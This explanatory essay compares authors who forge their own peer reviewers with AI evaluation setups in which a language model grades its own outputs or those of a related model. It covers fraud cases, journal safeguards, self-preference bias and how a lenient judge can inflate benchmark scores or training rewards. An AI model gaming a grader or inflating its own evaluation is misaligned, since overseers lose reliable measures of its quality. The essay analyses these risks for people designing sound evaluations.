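# Fake peer reviewers and AI models that grade their own work

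## How papers are reviewed and how AI models are graded

In peer review, an academic journal asks outside experts to assess a paper before an editor decides whether to publish it. Developers of artificial intelligence use a similar, newer procedure, in which one language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to answer in text) grades the answers of another. Both assessments are useful because they come from someone or something other than the author. Some researchers have defeated peer review by nominating themselves as reviewers under false names. A developer can create a similar problem, without deceiving anyone, by letting a model grade its own answers or those of a model that learned from it.

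### From submission to decision

An author submits a manuscript through a journal's online system. An editor looks at it first and either rejects it or invites reviewers. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance maintained by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), describes reviewers as experts on the subject who are usually not on the journal's staff. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the author does not learn their names. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is.

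Each reviewer writes a report for the author and may add confidential comments for the editor. Many journals also ask for a recommendation to accept, revise or reject, as described in *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals. The recommendation does not bind the editor, who weighs the reports and makes the decision. ICMJE holds the editor responsible for everything the journal prints.

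Editors find it increasingly hard to recruit reviewers. Silverchair, which runs the submission system ScholarOne, reported in 2026 that editors send an average of 4.5 invitations for every review they secure, nearly double the figure for 2018. For every hundred invitations, they wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never reply. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) shows the same trend in the share of invitations that reviewers accepted, which fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024.

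Many journals therefore ask authors to propose reviewers to the editor. Most of these nominated reviewers are real and honest. *The DOs and DON’Ts of Selecting Preferred Reviewers* (2015), from the journal Methods in Ecology and Evolution, says the list helps when an editor is struggling to find anyone, and that a nominee who is too busy can often suggest somebody else. The author of a paper on a narrow topic may also know the few competent readers better than the editor does. Jennifer Nyborg, a biochemist at Colorado State University, said in Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System* (2014) that most of the journals she submits to request at least five names. Practice varies a great deal, though. That year, *Anaesthesia and Intensive Care* refused nominations altogether, and an editor of *Osteoporosis International* said he often used them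 to rule people out.

AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review* analysed more than 35,000 submissions to the physics publisher's 37 journals between January 2024 and June 2025. Editors accepted 89% of papers read only by nominated reviewers, 78% of those read by a mixture, and 61% of those with no nominated reviewer. These figures do not establish leniency by themselves, because editors may treat different kinds of paper differently when they pick reviewers. Within a given manuscript, nominated reviewers recommended rejection 12% of the time and reviewers chosen by the editor 18%, a gap that is harder to explain that way. Some of it could still be due to expertise, if nominees understand a specialised paper better and find more merit in it. The publisher attributes the gap to leniency and advises editors to combine both kinds of reviewer.

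Journals try to limit the problem with rules on conflicts of interest. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* defines a potential conflict as any case where a secondary interest, such as money, may influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as the validity of research. Friendship, rivalry and intellectual conviction can also be secondary interests. Reviewers must disclose such interests to the editor and step aside if their review could be biased. COPE says more specifically that people should not review a paper by someone at their own institution, or by anyone who has been their mentor, mentee, close collaborator or joint grant holder in roughly the past three years.

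Under these rules, an editor only has to show that the author and reviewer have a tie that could have made the review unfair. Showing that the review was actually unfair would be very difficult. The rules also assume that the author and reviewer are two people. COPE deals with impersonation separately, as serious misconduct. A forged reviewer is an invented or stolen identity that the author or an accomplice controls, and it passes a conflict check because the editor sees two names.

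### From prompt to score

Suppose a developer has changed a chatbot and wants to know whether its answers have improved. The developer sends a fixed set of prompts to the model being assessed, called the candidate model, and collects its outputs. An ordinary program can grade some of these outputs by checking a multiple-choice answer against the correct one or by running the model's code against a set of tests. A verdict that can be determined this way, without a judge model, is called ground truth.

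No program can grade the output for a request to write an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii. So the developer sends the request and the output to a second model, the judge model, with written grading instructions, and a script turns the replies into a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named this practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model) and studied it systematically. The blog post request comes from the paper's question set.

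The instructions usually follow one of three formats: pairwise comparison, direct assessment or rubric-based evaluation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares all three. An invented example shows the difference. The prompt asks the candidate model to explain, in at most two sentences, why salt clears ice from roads and when it stops working. The model answers: "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so the ice melts even a few degrees below zero. With enough salt this works in any cold." The first sentence is right, but the second is false because even the saltiest brine freezes at about −21 °C.

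| Format | What the judge model receives | A sound verdict on the salt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | The prompt, the salt answer, and a rival answer that ends "In severe cold it stops working" | The rival is better |
| Giving a score | The prompt and the salt answer | 6 out of 10 |
| Checking a rubric | The prompt, the salt answer, and a list of yes-or-no criteria | At most two sentences: yes. Salt lowers the freezing point: yes. Salt stops working in severe cold: no. Total: 2 of 3 |

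Comparison suits questions of taste, where it is easier to say which of two answers is better than how good each one is. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten candidate models to 4,950 for a hundred. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4, the strongest judge model they had at the time, pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times.

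Scoring each answer separately avoids comparing answers in pairs, but it can miss small differences between them. The scores may also shift when the developer replaces the judge model, because there is no fixed standard for what a score of 6 means.

A rubric lets a grader score an answer without a rival answer or a scale, but somebody has to write it. Rubrics came into wide use later than the other two formats; the third format that Zheng and colleagues proposed was grading against a reference solution. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) shows how detailed rubrics can be. In this benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method), AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics contain 8,316 separate pass-or-fail items, arranged in a tree and weighted by importance. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath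 it, and the root gives the final score. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the paper being replicated.

Two simple measures make large sets of verdicts comparable. The win rate, which applies to the first format, is the share of comparisons that a candidate model wins. A model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons, with no ties, has a win rate of 60%. For rubrics, Pombal and colleagues define the judge model's false-positive rate as the share of items an output actually fails that the judge model marks as passed. If a candidate model's outputs fail 200 items and the judge model passes 30 of those, the rate is 15%. Unlike the win rate, the false-positive rate can't be computed from verdicts alone. It also requires ground truth, which is why Pombal and colleagues began with criteria that a program can verify, such as an instruction to use no commas.

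### Why developers do not simply ask people

Developers use AI models as graders largely because they are faster and cheaper than people. Starace and colleagues found that human experts took tens of hours to grade a single attempt at replicating a paper, while their judge model did it for about $66. Shorter outputs cost far less to grade. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive current models check the same 5,003 combinations of output and criterion. Depending on the model, the whole job took between 14 and 105 minutes and cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand verdicts. At these prices, a developer can regrade everything after each change to the candidate model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends in its documentation using many questions with slightly less reliable automatic grading rather than a few that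 people grade well by hand.

The deeper reason for using judge models is the lack of ground truth. When a program can check the output, it is faster and more reliable than any judge model, and the same documentation ranks it first. Developers use judge models for tasks that programs can't check, which include most of what people ask chatbots to do. They therefore rely on judge models most where the models' mistakes are hardest to catch.

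The early evidence that judge models were good enough came from comparing them with people. On the questions of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human graders in 85% of cases, and the human graders agreed with one another in 81%. Those figures leave out ties and verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers; with these counted as ties, they drop to 66% and 63%. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But average agreement is a weak test for favouritism, because a judge model could match people on 85 comparisons in a hundred and still favour one candidate model in most of the other 15. Testing whether judge models favour their own outputs, a tendency known as self-preference, requires a different measurement.

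Journal editors and AI developers both have trouble getting enough competent judgment. The easiest way for an editor to find reviewers is to ask the author for names, while a developer can often get grades most easily from a model it already has, perhaps the one being evaluated.

### Verdicts that report and verdicts that train

So far the verdicts only describe the candidate model. A developer can also use them to change it.

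A language model first learns from an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on material the developer selects for a purpose, such as several thousand prompts with good answers. It adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, to make answers like the examples more likely.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use example answers. The candidate model produces several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights so that answers with a high reward become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The reward can be based on ground truth, such as the share of tests that a piece of code passes. Where there is no ground truth, developers often use a reward model, which is trained, typically on people's choices between pairs of answers, to give any answer a score. *JudgeBench*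 (2024), a benchmark for judge models, explains that a reward model scores each answer separately and that the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one. An ordinary judge model with a rubric can also provide the reward, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that rubric verdicts are now used both in benchmarks and as training rewards. In self-rewarding training, the reward comes from the model being trained or from a copy of it.

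The salt answer meets two of the three criteria, so its reward should be about 0.67. Suppose the judge model wrongly passes it on the third. In a benchmark, the candidate model's score is then slightly too high, and the developer can correct it by grading the same output again with a better judge model. In reinforcement learning, the answer earns the full reward of 1, and the false sentence about "any cold" becomes more likely in the next round, where the same judge model will pass it again. Replacing the judge model afterwards does not undo the change to the candidate model's weights. The two uses overlap somewhat, since a developer may also use benchmark scores to choose which version to release, but a person still makes that choice, as an editor does with a review.

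The judge model in this example may have made its mistake because it had learned the same false claim as the candidate. A model that has learned that salt works in any cold will write that sentence as the candidate and pass it as the judge. This can happen without a salary, friendship or career at stake, and so without anything ICMJE would readily recognise as a secondary interest. The ties journals usually look for, such as a common employer or a shared paper, do not carry over neatly to models either. The judge and candidate can be the same weights under two sets of instructions, a large and a small model of one family, or the products of two companies, one of which trained its model on the other's outputs. An editor can start by checking that the author and reviewer are different people, but it is less clear what has to differ between two models, and by how much, before the judge's verdict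 counts as independent of the candidate.

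## How authors came to review their own papers, and how they were caught

An editor can look up whether a nominated reviewer exists, works in the right field and has published with the author, but it is much harder to find out who reads the invitation. The author supplies both the reviewer's name and the email address. An author who gives a real scientist's name with an email address he controls himself will receive the editor's messages and write the replies.

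Submission software made it easy for authors to review their own papers. Scientific American reported in 2014 that ScholarOne emailed login details to the address given for the invited reviewer, and whoever received them could sign in under the name the author had entered. The software did not check identity again. If a suspicious editor wrote to the reviewer, the message went to the same address.

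Some authors invented a reviewer, which a search for the person's publications can expose. Stealing a real expert's identity is harder to detect because the search turns up that expert's work. Robert Lindsay, an editor of *Osteoporosis International*, came across an author who had nominated a reviewer with her own first name and a different surname, which turned out to be her maiden name. The author isn't always the forger. In 2012 an unknown person got into an editor's account at the Elsevier journal *Optics & Laser Technology* and assigned papers to fake reviewer accounts. The journal retracted 11 papers but did not implicate the authors and let them resubmit.

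### From one author to hired agencies

Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher then at Dongguk University in South Korea, nominated real scientists and pseudonyms to review his papers, often giving addresses that led to him or his colleagues. Claudiu Supuran, editor-in-chief of *The Journal of Enzyme Inhibition and Medicinal Chemistry*, noticed how quickly the reviews came back, often within 24 hours. They were mostly favourable and suggested a few improvements, as honest reviews do. When Supuran confronted him in 2012, Moon admitted that he had written many of them. Several journals at the publisher Informa Healthcare retracted 28 papers. Moon took the blame but argued that editors should check whether reviewers share an institution or earlier papers with the author. That check might have caught his colleagues, but it would have found no earlier papers to compare for the pseudonyms.

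A larger case emerged in May 2013, when an author told Ali Nayfeh, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Vibration and Control*, that he had received emails from two people who claimed to be reviewing his paper and used Gmail accounts. Reviewers don't normally contact authors. SAGE, the publisher, wrote to the Gmail addresses and to the institutional addresses of the scientists whose names appeared on the accounts. One scientist replied that he had not sent the email and did not work in the field.

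About 20 people at SAGE then spent 14 months tracing who had reviewed what. They found 130 suspicious accounts, and authors who reviewed and cited one another abnormally often. SAGE retracted 60 papers. Peter Chen, an engineer then at the National Pingtung University of Education in Taiwan, was a co-author of nearly all of them. For most of the 60, the editors had used only nominated reviewers, so the ring could have supplied every review the editor saw. SAGE did not reinstate any of the papers, even when co-authors said they deserved another look.

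By late 2014, journals had retracted more than 110 papers in two years because of at least six such schemes. In August 2015, Springer retracted 64 articles from 10 journals after finding fabricated reviews and fake email addresses, Tanya Basu reported in Time. BioMed Central, which belonged to Springer, had already retracted 43 for similar reasons.

In April 2017 the cancer journal *Tumor Biology* retracted 107 papers at once. Many researchers in China hire companies to translate their manuscripts and submit them to journals. Quartz reported that, according to the publisher's investigation, such companies had supplied the journal with fake addresses for the nominated reviewers, along with the reviews. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the news site Retraction Watch, told Quartz it was unclear whether the authors knew. He thought the papers looked legitimate and the authors should probably resubmit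 them for proper review. Any authors who were unaware could not have declared the conflict on a disclosure form.

Forgers can pose as reviewers even when they cannot nominate anyone. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes fraud on OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that handles reviewing for most of the leading AI conferences. These conferences receive thousands or tens of thousands of papers at a single deadline, and many recruit volunteer reviewers through online forms. An impostor fills in the form with another researcher's name, employer and publications, but gives an email address that the impostor controls. The organisers check the publications, find them suitable and admit the impostor as a reviewer.

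The impostor still has to be assigned his own paper. Reviewers can bid for papers they want to review, and an algorithm matches papers to reviewers by expertise. An impostor can bid for his own paper, or adjust the false profile or even the paper's text until the algorithm matches the paper to the profile.

OpenReview's staff found 94 forged profiles in investigations between February and April 2024 and in April 2025. Of these, 92 used email addresses from reputed universities and two used the domains of defunct institutions. Nihar Shah told Retraction Watch that the platform had blocked all 94 before they could do any real damage. Based on his experience with AI conferences, he estimates that about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake.

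### The signs that exposed them

The first clue that a review was forged usually came from the circumstances of the review, and rarely from its text. SAGE's investigators did compare the wording of reviews, but only after they had found suspicious accounts.

Moon was caught because his reviews came back so quickly, and some of the reviews in the Chen case had taken only a few minutes. Oransky doubts that speed still gives forgers away, because they learned from the news coverage to wait. Odd email addresses have remained a useful clue for longer. In 2017 the editors of two Elsevier journals could not validate the addresses of some nominated reviewers. Elsevier then checked everything the same group of authors had submitted to its journals and decided to retract 26 papers, Retraction Watch reported. According to one retraction notice, the editor had accepted the paper based on three illegitimate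 reports. A free webmail address alone is weak evidence of fraud, because many honest researchers use one.

In a 2012 case that COPE discussed, three reviewers advised accepting a manuscript. An editor looked for their publications and found none. The journal compared IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, and found that a reviewer's matched the author's. It wrote to the authors and got no reply. It then looked for a senior official at their university to complain to and identified a vice principal, who turned out to be the senior author.

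A pattern across many papers is harder to hide than a fast reply. A forger can wait two weeks to send a review, but a ring is useful to its members only if they keep reviewing one another. Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE to retract more than 100 papers for manipulated peer review* (2022) describes an investigation that began when an editor noticed that one author had submitted at least 40 manuscripts in ten months. The journal's ethics team searched the lists of authors and editors for recurring names. Within a month, the investigation had grown from 50 papers to more than 300 submissions. No single review would have revealed this pattern, and a forger who reviews only one or two papers may not leave one.

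### Real nominees also lean towards acceptance

To see whether genuine nominees are too kind, researchers have compared their reports with those of reviewers whom editors found themselves.

Schroter, Tite and colleagues (2006), in *Differences in review quality and recommendations for publication*, studied papers at ten medical journals. Each paper had at least one reviewer suggested by the author and one chosen by the editor. If the editor had not picked anyone from the author's list, the journal's staff requested an extra review from someone on it. Trained raters who did not know the reviewer's identity scored each report with the Review Quality Instrument, a questionnaire that covers, for example, how clearly the reviewer identified the strengths and weaknesses of the method. Wager, Parkin and Tamber (2006), in *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, and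 Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, used the same instrument at BioMed Central journals.

*Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) used far more data, from the neuroscience section of the journal PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. Its measure of quality was weaker because it came from optional scores by editors who knew which reviewers the author had nominated.

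| Study | Sample | Quality of reports (nominees first) | Recommendations (nominees first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | 788 reviews of 329 papers | No clear difference: 2.58 and 2.64 out of 5 | Accept: 56.9% and 46.0%. Reject: 12.9% and 23.6% |
| Wager and colleagues | 200 reviews of 100 papers | No clear difference: 2.24 and 2.34 out of 5 | Accept: 47% and 35%. Reject: 10% and 23% |
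| Kowalczuk and colleagues | 800 reviews at three journals | No clear difference | Nominees more favourable at all three journals |
| Acuna and colleagues | 23,964 reviews of 7,965 papers | Nominees slightly lower | Nominees more favourable, even on the same paper |

The equal quality scores offer only limited reassurance. Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that the instrument measures how thorough a report is, but not whether its criticism is valid or whether the reviewer spotted the paper's flaws. A friendly reviewer could write a long, constructive report and still miss, or choose not to mention, a mistake that should have led to rejection.

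Researchers still disagree about why nominees lean towards acceptance. Schroter and colleagues thought nominees' expertise was the most plausible reason, and added that reviewers chosen by the editor may care less about the paper's question, or even want the paper rejected. Acuna and colleagues tested one version of the expertise explanation. The nominees in their data were somewhat more senior, as measured by how often others had cited their work, but more senior reviewers gave slightly harsher scores, so seniority can't explain the leniency. Familiarity with the exact topic still could, because citation counts don't measure it.

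Social pressure may also explain why reviewers nominated by authors are more favourable. This tendency was much stronger at the BMJ, where authors learned the reviewers' names, than at journals that kept them secret. Schroter and colleagues warned that other differences between the journals could be responsible, and the BMJ estimate is very imprecise. Kowalczuk and colleagues later compared two similar journals, only one of which disclosed names, and found nominees about equally favourable at both.

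Part of the raw gap between nominees and other reviewers comes from differences in the papers they review. Acuna and colleagues put the four recommendations (reject, major revision, minor revision and accept) on a scale of equal steps. Across all papers, nominees' recommendations were about 0.36 of a step higher than other reviewers'. On papers that had both kinds of reviewer, the difference was 0.22. *How many submissions are needed to discover friendly suggested reviewers?* (2023) cites earlier work in which the gap on the same submission was not significant, or disappeared in some fields. The gap persists in the large PLOS ONE sample and in AIP Publishing's figures, so it seems likely that nominees are modestly more lenient, at least at those journals.

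Author-nominated reviewers tend to favour acceptance, but how much this affects the decision depends on who else reviews the paper. At PLOS ONE, editors accepted 89% of papers with only nominated reviewers, 79% with a mixture of nominees and editors' choices, and 67% with only editors' choices. Schroter and colleagues found 106 papers on which nominees and other reviewers disagreed, and the final decision matched the nominees' preference in 54 of them. At the two journals that Kowalczuk and colleagues compared, the other reviewers' recommendations predicted the decision better than the nominees' did. Editors there rejected 30 papers for which the nominee had recommended acceptance or revision and the other reviewer had recommended rejection. They accepted only six papers for which the nominee had recommended acceptance and the other reviewer rejection.

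The tendency of author-nominated reviewers to favor acceptance can also fade during review. Wager and colleagues found that after authors had revised their papers, 65 reviewers nominated by authors and 66 chosen by editors recommended acceptance.

This leniency is a much smaller problem than forgery. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, more than four in ten nominees recommended major revisions or rejection, so their verdicts still helped to separate better papers from worse ones. An editor who knows roughly how lenient nominees are can discount their praise, but this doesn't work for a forged reviewer, because the author writes the verdict and will recommend acceptance whether the paper is good or bad.

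### What each safeguard checks

After the case of the three invented reviewers, COPE advised editors never to use only the reviewers an author prefers. Elsevier recommended the same in 2017. This is the best-supported safeguard, because a reviewer the editor finds independently gives at least one opinion the author does not control, and also reduces the effect of leniency among honest reviewers the author suggested.

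The rule is easy to adopt but hard to follow. The associate editor in COPE's case had invited two other reviewers, but neither replied. A forged reviewer always accepts the invitation, while busy researchers often don't, so an editor who waits for whoever answers will tend to end up with forged reviews. In the PLOS ONE data, genuine nominees accepted an average of 46% of invitations per paper, compared with 59% for reviewers the editors chose themselves. The rule therefore protects a journal only if the editor waits for an independent review before making a decision.

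Many journals also began asking for institutional email addresses. COPE's forum suggested requiring one in addition to any webmail address and writing to both. The message to the institutional address reaches the real scientist through an account the author did not set up, which is how SAGE got its answer from the man who had never heard of the paper. But strict rules shut out honest people, because some retired researchers have no institutional address and, as Oransky noted, many scientists in China use personal ones.

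The 94 OpenReview profiles showed that an email address can also be misleading. OpenReview had sent a link to each address, and someone had clicked it. This proved that the person could read the mailbox, but not that they were the researcher named in the profile. Many universities let members and visitors create aliases, extra addresses that deliver to an existing mailbox. An impostor with access to one university account could create an alias that resembled a colleague's name, or ask an accomplice elsewhere to do it. Shah and colleagues want universities to watch for aliases that match somebody else's name, which journals cannot do.

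ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a unique number, has a similar weakness. In 2014 SAGE said that journals could not require it of every reviewer because too few scientists had signed up. Shah and colleagues note that ORCID does not verify identity or stop anyone from registering twice. A forger can therefore obtain a new number. The number becomes useful when independent parties have added information to it, as when a university confirms employment or a publisher confirms authorship. Richard Northover of STM, a trade association of academic publishers, suggested using these "trust markers" instead of, or alongside, institutional addresses.

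Shah and colleagues recommend going further and linking the reviewer to past papers. The platform would check that the earlier papers and the new review came from the same account or email address, or have the reviewer log in through ORCID and compare the number with the one on those papers. An impostor can copy someone's publication list in a few minutes, but passing this check would require control of an account that the real researcher had used to publish. The check doesn't work for newcomers who have no papers on the system, so Shah and colleagues propose that an established researcher vouch for them and share the consequences of any misconduct. Vouching may deter a stranger more than a group of accomplices, who can vouch for one another if they accept the risk.

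Removing duplicate accounts helps against people who need many identities, such as the ring behind the 130 accounts at SAGE. Around 2014, Elsevier began a pilot to merge accounts across 100 of its journals. On OpenReview, merging also makes it harder for a real researcher to keep a second profile with a different employer to avoid the conflict-of-interest rules. Duplicate removal has to be repeated because many conferences import the previous year's reviewer list, so an undetected impostor can receive invitations every year.

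OpenReview has adopted several of the recommendations, but Shah and colleagues give no figures on how many forgeries each one stops. None of the identity checks would catch two real researchers who agree to praise each other's work. Some conferences limit this by partly randomizing paper assignments, so that a reviewer can't count on getting a friend's submission. Publishers could demand passports from everyone, but STM's guidance reserves those for cases where other evidence fails, and Northover warned against excluding legitimate scholars. Journals still let authors nominate reviewers because editors are already short of them. In *Ten simple rules for suggesting reviewers during a paper submission*, Schwartz, Markel and colleagues (2026) still encourage authors to propose names.

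### When the editor has the tie

PLOS ONE stopped accepting reviewer nominations in 2014, which prevented authors from using Moon's method there. But the 2022 investigation found about 100 published papers with suspected improper authorship and conflicts of interest that had compromised review. Some of the recurring names belonged to the academic editors who had managed the reviews, and an editor who favours an author can pick friendly reviewers without forging anything.

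A small number of editors can account for a large share of a journal's retractions. Slashdot's *Retraction-Prone Editors Identified at Megajournal PLoS ONE* quotes Nature's report on an analysis of PLOS ONE's records from 2006 to 2023. The analysis found that 45 editors had handled 1.3% of the articles but more than 30% of the 702 that the journal had retracted by early 2024. Twenty-five of these editors had also written PLOS ONE papers that the journal later retracted. The figures do not show that any particular editor was dishonest, since careless editors and those who handle risky subjects would also have more retractions.

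Retraction counts give only a rough idea of how common compromised review is. Retraction Watch had counted about 450 retractions for compromised review in the five years to 2017, but recent totals often combine it with other misconduct. In *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles*, Cheng, Yang and Allen (2026) found 10,409 retracted papers from paper mills, businesses that produce and sell manuscripts, in the Retraction Watch database up to 2024. Retraction Watch says the database now holds more than 66,000 retractions of all kinds. One Elsevier journal, *Science of the Total Environment*, had retracted 165 papers in 2026 by September, mostly for suspicious changes of authorship or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). A journal that investigates carefully will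 retract more papers, so a high count may partly reflect better policing.

Researchers can measure ties between editors and authors without waiting for a retraction. *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (2023) matched half a million papers at six publishers with the editors who handled them. In October 2026 a team presented EditorCheck, a tool from the University of Toulouse that takes the editor's name from a published paper's records and searches for earlier papers the editor wrote with any of the authors. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) covered the results, which concern the publishers PLOS and MDPI.

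PLOS bars editors from handling papers by anyone they have published with in the previous five years. MDPI's limit is three years. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Mundo pequeno* reports that a check of 340,000 PLOS papers and 172,000 MDPI papers found more than 8,000 breaches at PLOS and about 2,500 at MDPI. ScienceWatchdog.id's *Ribuan Artikel Ilmiah Memiliki Potensi Konflik Kepentingan antara Editor dan Penulis* (2026) gives the combined total as 10,695, or roughly one paper in fifty. The rate is higher at PLOS, about 2.4% against 1.5%, but its rule covers two more years of collaboration, so the difference is weak evidence about which publisher's editors behave better.

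EditorCheck's developers stress that a breach need not mean dishonest review. It does show that the publishers were not enforcing rules they could have checked using their own records. Jesús Mena-Chalco, a professor at the Federal University of ABC in Brazil, told Pesquisa FAPESP that a shared paper is an imperfect sign of closeness. Two people on a paper with hundreds of authors may never have spoken. Old friends or members of the same grant committee who have never published together can have much closer ties that a search of publications won't find.

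## Deciding whether an AI grading arrangement has the same conflict

A forged reviewer helps an author most when five conditions hold together:

1. The author chooses the judge.
2. The verdict has the same source as the work.
3. The person who relies on the verdict does not know about the tie.
4. The author gains from a good verdict.
5. No other check stands behind it.

Peter Chen's ring probably met all five conditions on most of its papers, because the editors consulted only nominated reviewers. An AI grading arrangement may meet only some of the conditions.

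In a journal, one person can write the paper, pick the reviewer and get the credit. With AI models, these roles are usually split between the candidate model, which writes the answer, and its developer, which picks the judge model and benefits from a high score. The table therefore treats the candidate model and its developer as one side.

| Arrangement | Own side picks the judge | Same source | Tie unknown to whoever relies on the verdict | Own side gains | No other check |
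|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| A model scores itself on a benchmark | Yes, if its developer runs the test | Yes | Rarely, if the report names the judge | Yes | Depends on the benchmark |
| A developer picks a judge from its own model family | Yes | Partly | Rarely, if the report names the judge | Yes | Depends on the benchmark |
| A candidate model learned from the judge's outputs | Not necessarily | Partly | Often | Yes | Depends on the benchmark |
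| Self-rewarding training | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the model really improves | Often, while training runs |
| One model writes a paper and its review | Yes in an automated research system, no at a conference | Yes | No in a research system, usually at a conference | Yes | Often in a research system, rarely at a conference |

The tie through training data is the hardest to see. Two models from different companies look as independent as two reviewers with different surnames, and a reader would have to know what the candidate model was trained on to discover the tie. In self-rewarding training, the developer knows about the tie because it set up the training, and it gains nothing from an inflated reward if the model gets worse. The pressure to inflate rewards comes from the training itself, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely whether or not they are right.

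The choice of judge can decide a result even when no model favours its own work. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes an online conference for AI-led research, where three judge models rated the same 253 papers from 1 to 6. GPT-5's ratings averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23.

Newer models differ at least as much. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for only 7%. Generous ratings do little harm if a judge is equally generous to every candidate, but these reviewers also ranked the papers differently. The correlations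 between their rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer that can try several judges and report only one could therefore change its model's standing through its choice of judge.

### What a model's lack of intent changes

The best argument against the comparison is that Hyung-In Moon, who reviewed his own papers, wanted them accepted whatever their quality, so the editor learned little from his recommendations. A judge model has no career to advance and may well fail an answer, even one it wrote itself. Benchmark reports also often name the judge, whereas Moon's method only worked if nobody knew who the reviewer was. On this view, a model that grades itself is an imperfect measuring instrument, and people who call the arrangement a conflict are alleging misconduct that never happened.

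In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested how well review scores predicted ICLR's 2026 decisions. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews, predictions from the average human score reached 0.822 and those from the average AI score reached 0.710. The AI reviews predicted decisions less well than the human ones, but far better than a forger's automatic approvals would. In that respect, a judge model is closer to an honest, lenient nominee than to Moon.

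However, journals' conflict rules have always covered any tie that could distort the verdict, whether or not the reviewer intends it to. A tie between models can distort the verdict when the judge and candidate make the same errors.

Suppose two candidate models each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. The judge model is related to the first candidate and has learned 15 of the same false claims, so it marks those 15 answers correct. It catches all of the second candidate's mistakes. The first candidate scores 95 and the second scores 80, although they are equally accurate.

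The extra 15 points are wrong answers that the judge passed. Subtracting the same amount from both scores, as an editor might do with lenient nominated reviewers, would not change that gap.

Some evidence suggests that models share such gaps. Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers built on GPT and Claude models assess ICLR papers, and the AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) covers a December study in which eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the eight reviews left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. This suggests that adding a second or an eighth model leaves many of the same gaps, although the study can't show that the models were wrong, because it measures agreement with people, who also make mistakes.

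The developer also has an ordinary commercial interest in the score, since a high one can bring customers and investment. It often picks the judge, writes the judge's instructions and decides which results to publish. This can matter even if the developer is honest, because a developer that tries four judges may sincerely believe that the most favourable one is the most accurate.

The common source matters most for bias because it can distort the verdict itself. Choosing the judge adds bias through selection, and without another check, more of the distortion reaches the final decision. Secrecy matters mainly for blame, since disclosing that the judge and candidate are the same model doesn't change the scores, although it lets readers discount them. Gain also matters mainly for blame, but it gives the developer a reason to look for a lenient judge. A developer that grades its own model in-house,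 discloses this and means well can therefore be blameless and still get the wrong answer.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Peer review and AI grading overlap when the same model, or a related one, helps write a paper and then reviews it. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR 2026 submission and asked for help on social media. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, then analysed all 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews. It classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*. Pangram classified very few of the papers as entirely AI-written.

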